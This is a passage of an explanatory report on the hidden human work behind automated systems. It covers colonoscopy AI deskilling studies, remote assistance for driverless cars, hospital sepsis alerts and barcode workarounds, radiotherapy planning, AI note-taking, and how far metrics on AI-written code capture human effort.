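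A detection rate isn't the same as the recovery rate r, because it also covers adenomas that the software would have marked. But the unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth, and if r fell by a similar proportion, system A's r would drop from 0.98 to about 0.78 and its failures would rise from 1 to about 11 per 1,000.

Critics doubt that the software caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Busier or more tired doctors might find less. He also asks whether people with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in procedures to Poland suspending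 its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. So both the workload and the mix of patients changed at about the same time as the technology. The researchers adjusted for some patient characteristics but couldn't adjust for fatigue, and they lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). These are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

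Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced ones. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so they don't rule out a modest loss.

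Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. The loss might therefore be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be somewhat reassuring, but it would not help a clinic that uses AI every week and has to manage without it when it breaks down.

The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors there also had it for only some of their patients. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI didn't decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may naturally improve in that time, which could hide a loss. Together, the three studies show that deskilling is possible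 in this field, but not that it is usual. The Polish researchers likewise called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about their study.

In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a decline would be a bad sign. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the colon. They argue that this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

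Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the months after the Polish centres introduced AI, the figures were 25.3% with it and 22.4% without. A combined figure of 24.0% would not have shown how well the doctors would cope without the software.

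## How much human help stands behind the safety figures of driverless cars?

A driverless taxi also has people who help it when it gets stuck, but they usually sit in an office hundreds of miles away. Most of what the public knows about their work comes from letters that seven US companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026, after he sent each company 14 questions. In the letters, the companies explain the procedure fairly well but leave out how often people change what a car does.

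### From a car's question to its next move

The companies use different names for remote assistance and describe much the same sequence:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. Motional's cars first come to a safe stop and send a proposed plan with the request. Waymo's cars may ask even when they could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free agent. At Waymo, this must be someone who has passed a test for that type of request.
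3. The agent looks at what the car's cameras and other sensors show, then answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests a path.
4. The car's software compares the answer with what it detects around it, and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the suggestions people give Aurora's driverless trucks to the advice dispatchers give human truck drivers. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo objects to a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents don't monitor any particular car.

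According to Waymo's letter, agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and most of the time the car resolves the question before the agent replies. In one example from the letter, an agent proposed a path, but the car had spotted a cyclist about to ride into that path and waited for the road to clear.

The companies' main defence of their safety figures is that the car starts each exchange with a remote assistant, the exchange is short, and the car does not have to follow the advice. Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audit its programme in 2025. By Waymo's account, the auditors spent several days at one of its sites and confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidelines on remote assistance. Such an audit is better evidence than a company's description alone, because the auditors saw some work-as-done.

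However, a car that keeps control of the driving may still need help to carry on. Aurora says that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for help went unanswered. Waymo's cars also remained in control during the San Francisco power cut, but some blocked the street while they waited.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance. Six of the seven companies say their staff don't do this. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

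Tesla is the exception. Its letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10.

### What 70 agents could be doing

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer declined to say how many remote agents the company employed. Later that month, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that each week drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The US staff include a team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

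That makes about 43 cars per agent. Futurism, which puts the figure at 41, says the ratio supports Waymo's claim that software controls the cars the vast majority of the time, and rough arithmetic also supports it. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, they take about 267,000 hours to drive their 4 million miles a week. The agents could attend to moving cars for at most 4.4% of that time, so they can't be secretly driving the fleet.

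The same figures are much less informative about how often cars request help. Spread over 400,000 rides, 11,760 hours comes to 106 seconds of agent time per ride. If a typical request took 30 seconds, the agents could handle an average of up to 3.5 requests per ride, and if it took 10 seconds, more than 10. The true rate must be lower, because agents need some slack and do other jobs, such as checking whether a cabin is clean. But the staffing is compatible with rates as different as one request in 50 rides and two requests per ride.

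The fleet has grown since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas in October. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of agents. If there were still 70 agents, there would be 57 to 64 cars for each, and Waymo would need 93 to 105 agents to restore February's ratio.

Waymo may not need to keep the ratio. It told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it would adjust staffing as the rate kept falling. But expansion may push the rate back up. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script to handle.

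Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, guards against overloading its agents without relying on accurate demand forecasts. It tracks how busy they are in real time, and when they have too much to do, it can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. With fewer robotaxis available, the company loses some rides, but fewer cars wait in the road for an answer.

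### The number that no company would give

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their driverless cars invoke remote assistance, and in what share of those sessions human input changes the car's driving plan. His office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Most of the companies cited confidentiality. Waymo wrote that the data would show competitors its engineering progress and growth strategy. Tesla wrote that answering some of Markey's questions would reveal trade secrets. Nuro added that disclosing details could create security vulnerabilities or compromise privacy. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures. Zoox's letter doesn't address the question.

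Two companies also argued that the number would mislead people. May Mobility said that its rate changes as the technology improves and that companies have no standard way of counting. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding its software, because the car usually resolves the situation before a human responds.

Waymo is right that a request, like one of Amazon's reviews, isn't the same as a rescue. But Markey also asked how often the human input changed the plan, which addresses this objection. Waymo withheld that figure as well. It has the records to work it out, because it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and it breaks down requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

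Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles and that about 6% do now, which it attributes to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them involving obstacles. The total would now be about 11 if the other 10 had stayed constant, but 1,500 if the 90 had.

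Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects that the companies keep their use of human assistants quiet because openness would show "how not-capable these systems really are", as she told Wired, according to Futurism. She argues that if people understood how often assistants were interacting with the cars, they would see how far away truly autonomous vehicles are.

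The refusals fit Cummings's explanation, since a company with a good number would have a reason to publish it, as Waymo does with its crash data. They would also make sense if no company wanted to be the first to give its rivals a benchmark. For Waymo at least, the staffing figures limit how much help the cars can get, although several questions per ride would probably surprise most passengers. Cummings's inference from interactions to capability needs some caution, because a high rate of interactions could mean that the cars are either incompetent or careful.

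### Delays on the line

The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Markey's report gives these one-way figures, in milliseconds. A dash means it gives no number.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
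| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats the spread as a safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a delay limit for remote assistance.

A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 9 feet during a connection delay of 250 milliseconds. If a remote agent takes 5 seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car covers over 180 feet. In remote assistance, the agent's response time therefore matters far more than the connection delay, and neither matters much if the car has stopped. The connection delay is more serious for Tesla, because a remote driver has to react to a moving picture, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

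Markey (2026) wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, asking it to investigate the industry, but granted that remote operators "may, in fact, be an important redundancy mechanism".

On the same day, 31 March, his office announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for the operators' location and qualifications, latency and reporting. He doesn't appear to have introduced it since. California legislators have been considering a bill that would, among other things, set requirements for remote assistants, with civil penalties for violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The state has also collected counts of human takeovers in its disengagement reports, which a later section covers.

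### The school bus in Austin

In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of what happened in one case when an agent answered wrongly.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

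A Waymo near a school bus sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and so did the car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

The car was right to stop. If it would have stayed there without the agent's answer, the agent spoiled a good result, which the model represents as h. If it would have driven on anyway, the agent only missed a chance to prevent a violation.

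The second possibility is real. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

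Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for questions of this type. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but the car in Austin had requested the same information it would have needed to detect that the answer was wrong.

Markey's report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated pictures. The first is unlikely, because Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad and this one was in Michigan. A picture delayed by a fraction of a second would not easily explain the mistake either, since the bus had already been stationary long enough for three cars to pass it. The agent may have misread the picture or the question, or had a poor view, but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September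 2026.

Crash statistics won't include this event, because there was no crash. Waymo's other figures don't help much either. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, telling senators that its cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters every single week". That total, like the one for dark signals in San Francisco, doesn't show how many encounters involved an agent.

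### Tesla's crashes under remote control

A car may have no chance to reject a remote driver's mistake. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes two crashes of this kind in Austin. Both accounts come from reports Tesla filed with NHTSA, parts of which it had previously asked the agency to redact.

In July 2025, the safety monitor in a Tesla, an employee who sits in the car in case something goes wrong, asked for remote help. A remote operator took over, sped up and drove the car over the curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator took control of another Tesla and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles an hour. Each car had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The second crash happened below the 10-mile-an-hour limit that Tesla described to Markey two months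 later, so the limit may make these crashes less severe but doesn't prevent them.

At least one more crash involving a remote operator followed. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that Tesla had submitted four additional crash reports, including one about a Model Y crash formally classified as a remote operator collision. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), a German article that apparently describes the same event, says that the operator steered the car into a tree stump, causing little damage.

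According to the article, Tesla had never before named a human operator as the cause of a crash in its reports to NHTSA. If so, anyone searching the earlier reports by stated cause would have missed the crashes involving the fence and the barricade.

A newsletter critical of Tesla gives a higher count. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports. The operators didn't necessarily cause five crashes, because an intervention may also have failed to prevent a crash or come after it.

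Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky its remote driving is, because the company hasn't disclosed how often it happens. Three crashes would be alarming if there were only 30 takeovers, but if there were 30,000, remote driving might be better than leaving cars stranded in traffic. In the July 2025 case, the car already needed help when the operator took over and damaged it. The model doesn't distinguish a car that needs help from a damaged one, because it counts both as failures.

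Any safety figure for Tesla's robotaxi service should include the crash into the fence, even though it would be unfair to blame the software for it. A pedestrian next to that fence would have faced the same danger whoever was driving.

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's robotaxis were driving with no safety monitor in the car. According to Futurism, Electrek reported at the time that Tesla appeared to have people watching from a second car that followed the robotaxi for the whole trip. Both statements can be true, in which case a count of monitors inside robotaxis would have fallen to zero while people were still helping from outside.

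### What Waymo's crash comparison measures

Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that, over the first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is its main safety figure. At the February hearing, Peña claimed that the cars were also 12 times less likely than human drivers to be involved in a crash that injured a pedestrian. Both figures come from Waymo's own analyses, and Futurism notes that critics accuse the company of cherry-picking data.

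If the comparison is sound, it applies to the cars and the people supporting them as one system. The safety record over 127 million miles reflects every good and bad answer from an agent, the mechanics' maintenance of the cars, and the managers' decisions about where the cars should operate.

This is the right thing to measure for other road users, because they encounter the whole service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, similarly told senators at the hearing that there are no driverless cars, because the companies that develop and deploy them are the drivers. According to CBS News, he also said that a car is only as safe as the company responsible for it.

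The figure reflects both the software and the people who help it, but it still gives some evidence about the software alone. For every 100 serious crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 10. If the software were only as safe as those drivers, the remote agents would have to be preventing the other 90, a recovery rate of 0.9 for the most serious crashes.

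Remote agents seem unlikely to prevent crashes in real time, because they take seconds to answer questions, and Waymo writes that requests for help aren't designed for that purpose. No remote agent could have reacted in time to make a difference on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. Shepardson relays Waymo's statement that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

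Agents can still prevent crashes indirectly, for example by guiding a car around an emergency scene or telling it that a junction isn't safe to cross. Nobody knows how many serious crashes they prevent this way, but it is probably a small part of the 90. They are likely to matter more for the number of rides completed, because a car that stops and waits may hurt nobody but still fails to deliver its passenger. Hidden human help is therefore a stronger reason to question the 400,000 rides a week than the crash comparison.

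The comparison also can't be applied to a fleet with fewer agents per car. Slower answers would probably leave more cars stopped in the road, as in San Francisco, without changing crashes per mile much. But if a company short of agents reprogrammed its cars to request help less often, crashes could rise, even though each car would appear more independent.

Waymo could test this with data it already has. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, or another 127 million in about 32 weeks, so the company could compare crash rates from periods with different numbers of cars per agent. Outsiders could check the result only if Waymo also published how many agents were on duty and how often they changed a car's plan.

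## What do staff do to make automated systems work in hospitals?

Much hospital software can't finish its job without staff, because it only produces a warning or a draft that someone has to act on. Hospitals and developers tend to judge such software by the accuracy of its output or by how patients fare. With either measure, they can credit the software for what staff did, or the reverse.

Suppose a program flags 90 of every 100 patients who have a dangerous infection. On a well-staffed ward, doctors and nurses treat 85 of those 90 in time, but on a ward short of nurses they treat only 45. The program is equally accurate on both wards because accuracy doesn't measure the work staff do to turn a warning into treatment.

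Patient outcomes reflect the work of staff, but the software may get the credit. If a hospital buys a warning program and hires five nurses to respond to its warnings, deaths may fall mainly because of the nurses. If it hires nobody, deaths may stay the same, and managers may blame the program even though its warnings were right. In *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, an opinion piece with no measurements of its own, Price and Von Raesfeld (2026) argue that earlier detection doesn't improve outcomes unless care also comes earlier. They write that software can raise an alert in minutes, while the clinical response can take weeks.

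Researchers seldom record what staff do between the software's output and the patient's outcome, which you would need to know to divide the credit fairly between staff and software. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications on AI in health care. Although 233 dealt with decision support or implementation, only 13 of the 275 (4.7%) recorded any measure of workflow or process. The percentage is rough, because the reviewers relied heavily on keyword rules to select publications from more than 27,000 records. But the rules favoured publications on implementation and prospective trials, which should be more likely than most to include such measures.

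### From alert to treatment at Duke

Sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can cause organ failure, is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, a warning system they built for the emergency department of Duke University Hospital.

An earlier alert had failed there. For some high-risk patients it popped up more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The team therefore put a nurse between the new software and the doctors:

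1. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Patients above 60% appear in red on an iPad, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks the iPad and phones the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients.
3. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse may not make this decision.
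4. If the patient does need it, the nurse follows the case on the iPad until staff have completed the recommended treatment, which involves dozens of steps within six hours.

Clinicians at Duke thought that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, so the team designed most of the software's functions to support follow-up.

The team tested the model on past records of emergency visits from March to August 2018. It scored 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Despite the high score, only 20% of its warnings at the 60% threshold were correct, because far more patients stay free of sepsis than develop it. If nurses made calls about 100 patients marked in red, about 80 of those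 patients would not be about to develop sepsis, and the nurses and doctors would have to work out which 20 were.

The nurses soon added a step that the designers had not planned. Before phoning a doctor, they read through the patient's electronic record so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence". They also worked to manage the conversations with doctors, which Sendak and colleagues describe as emotional labour. Nurses traditionally assess patients in person, but these nurses became expert at evaluating sepsis from a distance. Emergency doctors didn't see the iPad, so they experienced Sepsis Watch as a phone call from a nurse.

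The evidence for this work comes mainly from an independently funded anthropologist, who observed clinical practice for more than 30 hours and conducted 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators. The team calculated the accuracy score from records of past visits, without any phone calls, so the score couldn't include this work. The team reported that the system was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, which shows only that the software was running. After a call, the iPad shows whether the doctor chose treatment, but the nurses read the patients' records outside the app.

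The software's unaided performance at treating sepsis is zero by design, because no patient receives treatment unless a doctor agrees. But a good list of patients may well help a nurse do better, and on past data the model consistently detected more cases early than any other method the team tried, often hours before doctors had made the diagnosis.

The team registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve. Such a trial evaluates the model and staff together, so its result, like Waymo's crash record, wouldn't apply to a hospital that bought the model without a team of nurses to make the calls. In its one-page fact sheet for clinicians, the team sensibly credits the "workflow", not the model, with improving compliance with the treatment steps.

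Duke planned and paid for much of the human work, including a full-time post to help staff adopt the tool, so only part of that work was hidden. Sendak and colleagues were describing their own product, which they had licensed to a company, and they don't report how often reading the record changed what a nurse told the doctor. They acknowledge that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later, so learning when to doubt it was probably part of the staff's contribution.

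### What a bar-code log can get wrong

When nurses scan bar codes before giving medicines, the software checks the person instead of the person checking the software. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software compares them with the patient's medication record. If they don't match, the software alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. A central database stores every alert, override and dose, so it might seem a complete account of work-as-done.

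In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues compared this account with what nurses did. Between 2003 and 2006 they studied a Midwestern teaching hospital and a group of four East Coast hospitals. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff and managers, and attended meetings about the scanners. They also used an analysis of how the process could fail and one month of override logs covering more than 300,000 doses.

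They found 15 types of workaround. Seven omitted a step, such as checking the label by eye, one changed the order of steps, and seven added or altered a step without authorisation. Several would leave a normal entry in the log:

| What the nurse did | What the log would show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's bar code fixed to a cart, a doorjamb or the nurse's own belt | Patient identified | Wrong patient |
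| Scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package | Full dose of the right medicine | Another package holds a different medicine or strength |
| Recorded the medicine before the patient swallowed it | Medicine taken | Patient never takes it |
| Gave part of a dose but recorded all of it | Full dose given | Wrong dose |
| Confirmed a colleague's high-risk medicine without looking at it | Second check completed | Wrong medicine or dose |

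A scan log can show that staff followed procedure when they did not, and the times it records may also be unreliable. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of electronic medication systems, found that nurses sometimes gave medicines from a printed list and signed them off in the system before or after giving them.

Koppel and colleagues link the workarounds to 31 causes, including dead batteries, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, carts too large for the room, and scanning reminders stuck over the bar code. Nurses may also have good reasons not to scan, such as when reaching the wristband would wake the patient. The researchers found no malice behind the workarounds. They recommend redesigning equipment and procedures, because telling staff to follow the rules is unlikely to be enough.

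Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medicines and 4.2% of the patients they recorded. These rates don't measure how often nurses used workarounds or made errors. A nurse who overrides an alert because the wristband is torn may still confirm the patient's name aloud. Another nurse may work around the system by scanning a copy of the wristband on the cart, which needs no override. The reasons nurses entered for overrides, a form of work-as-disclosed, are often uninformative. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, nurses entered little more than that the bar code would not scan.

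A falling override rate can be a bad sign. Suppose nurses on a ward override 40 of every 1,000 patient scans because of damaged wristbands. If someone prints spare copies of the wristband bar codes and tapes them to the cart, overrides may fall to zero, although nobody is checking patients' identities any better. If the nurses also use the copies for patients whose wristbands are intact, they are checking less than before, even though the override rate has fallen.

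The scanners also prevented mistakes. Over one year at the East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to switch to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding the alert, almost four for every 1,000 times that staff gave a medicine or identified a patient. A fair account has to include both the staff mistakes that scanners caught and the scanner failures that staff made up for.

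Koppel and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients or rank the workarounds by risk, and hospitals have changed their equipment since. The nurses also knew that the researchers were watching, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual. To reduce this effect, researchers in four Dutch hospitals disguised the purpose of their observations, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which uses data from 2014 to 2016.

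### Workarounds that protect and endanger patients

Staff also work around electronic health records, the systems in which hospitals store notes, orders and test results. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) draws on about 200 hours of video of 31 doctors, 13 nurses and 3 clerks at a Dutch university hospital, and on interviews with them. It identifies 15 reasons for workarounds. Sometimes the software lacked the right option. For example, it offered prednisone, a steroid, in doses of 2.5 or 5 milligrams when the doctor wanted 3.75. Sometimes it required information that neither the doctor nor the patient had. Staff also deliberately put important facts in the wrong field because colleagues were more likely to notice them there.

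Blijleven and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, call workarounds "double-edged swords". Overriding an alert can get an urgent medicine to a patient sooner. But using a system's emergency mode when there is no emergency bypasses its security checks, and other workarounds have led to patients receiving the wrong medicine or dose. A count of overrides therefore can't show whether staff made care safer.

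Some doctors order a drug they know is wrong so that the alert will suggest the right one. This may be a quick way to look up the answer. But if a hospital counted every such alert as an error prevented by the software, its total would include mistakes that nobody was going to make.

Workarounds can also cause harm over time. If staff don't report them, designers never learn about the underlying problem, and the next person has to work around it again.

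Nobody has a good estimate of whether workarounds protect patients more often than they endanger them. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that workarounds can both undermine and improve safety, but that few researchers had measured their effects. Only 17 of the studies defined the term, which makes their findings hard to combine.

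### Faster radiation plans

In radiotherapy, a specialist called a dosimetrist plans how to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital system with five sites in North America for the first 12 months that it routinely used an AI planning tool, which they call RadPlan. The software drafts a plan, and clinicians review and adjust it.

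The study had 42 participants: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers interviewed 24 of them, held five workshops and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. In the early months, the official figures were all good, and one administrator called them "gold." Planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better.

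Meanwhile, staff were changing how they worked in ways those figures didn't measure. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's version. A physicist felt that his sense of a good plan was "getting a bit lazy", and a senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

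Part of the time saving may have come from less checking. Suppose a plan used to take 100 minutes, including 15 spent making extra versions to compare with the first. A dosimetrist who skips the extra versions takes 15% less time, even if the software speeds up nothing else. Ehsan and colleagues don't say how much of the 15% saving came from such changes. Skipping the extra versions may have been reasonable, since even sceptical staff thought it rational to trust the software on simple tumours, and the researchers saw no resulting errors.

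Some participants found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another organised a weekly bet on RadPlan's output, and the colleague with the closest guess won a free coffee. An oncologist watched for quick approvals and reviewed the work without AI after approving three cases in a row too easily.

The study is better evidence that such changes can go unmeasured than that people lost skill. The researchers describe no comparison group and don't explain how the 15% was calculated. They tested skill only informally, by asking "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch in a workshop. They report that this took longer than it used to, but give no times. The Polish colonoscopy researchers at least counted adenomas before and after. The radiotherapy study also shows signs of careless record-keeping, since it attributes quotations to physicists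 13 and 14 but lists only 12 physicists in its table of participants.

When staff became worried about relying on the software, the researchers added a display of what colleagues had done in similar cases, when and why. Staff said this helped them question the software, so the year does not reliably show what happens when a hospital installs such a tool without that addition.

One oncologist said that in one month staff had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the software had missed. This is the closest the study comes to recording rescues, but nobody can calculate a recovery rate from it without the number of plans and the number of breaches that staff also missed. The staff had used their records of such cases to resist a staffing cut, which gave them a motive to emphasise their importance, but also a reason to write down work that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

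### Checking time in AI note-taking

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Clinicians then read the draft, correct it and add what it missed. The net time saved is the time clinicians used to spend writing notes minus the time they now spend on these tasks.

Suppose a doctor used to write a note in six minutes. Software now drafts it, but she needs two minutes to read the draft and one to correct it. A company could advertise six minutes saved on writing, although she saves only three minutes per patient overall. If she starts signing drafts without reading them, she saves all six minutes, but any mistakes go into the record. A trial that reports only the total time spent on notes would therefore make careless doctors look better than careful ones. To interpret the saving, you would also need to know how long doctors spent checking, what they changed and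 how many errors remained.

Some of this work may also move into time that isn't counted as documentation. Price and Von Raesfeld argue that note-taking tools, alerts and automated triage often shift effort towards interpretation and coordination when hospitals don't reorganise work around them. They give no figures for how much effort shifts.

Clinicians expect something similar from agentic AI, which would carry out several steps of clinical or administrative work without waiting for instructions. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants anticipated less routine administration and better coordination of care, but also more work supervising the software, checking its output and handling exceptions.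 One theme the researchers reported was that automation redistributes work rather than removing it. The participants were volunteers, some of whom may have had strong views about AI, and their expectations don't show how long checking would take.

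## What do figures on AI agents and AI-written code leave out?

Software developers who use AI have to check its drafts, just as doctors have to check AI-drafted notes. Companies mostly describe AI-assisted software development with two output metrics, neither of which measures human time. An agent's completion rate is the share of attempted tasks that it finished successfully. The AI-written share of code is the percentage of lines added to a company's software that an AI model wrote.

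Suppose a developer wants her online shop to accept gift cards, and she uses an agent to write the code:

1. She specifies the job, including what should happen when a card covers only part of the price.
2. She splits it into three tasks, because the agent lost track when she gave it the whole job.
3. The agent goes wrong on the second task, so she throws away its work and restarts it with clearer instructions.
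4. She reviews the code and tries it out.
5. She repairs a rounding error by rewriting 10 lines.

The agent wrote 490 of the final 500 lines, or 98%, and completed all three tasks. The attempt she threw away affects neither figure if the log keeps only the final outcome of each task. Her part took three hours, but a developer who typed one sentence, glanced at the result and changed 10 lines could report the same 98% after ten minutes.

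### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80% figure is Claude's share of the lines merged to production. Anthropic considers it conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% is therefore probably a fair or low estimate of Claude's share. It doesn't measure human effort per change, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. The company describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the work instead of typing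 the code.

The share of code written by Claude could have risen from almost nothing to 80% without anyone writing less, because the total also grew. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, nearly all her own, she now merges 800. With Claude writing 80% of them, the other 160 are still more than her old total. Some of these will be machine-generated, or Claude's lines that the tracking missed, so she may write far fewer by hand. One employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

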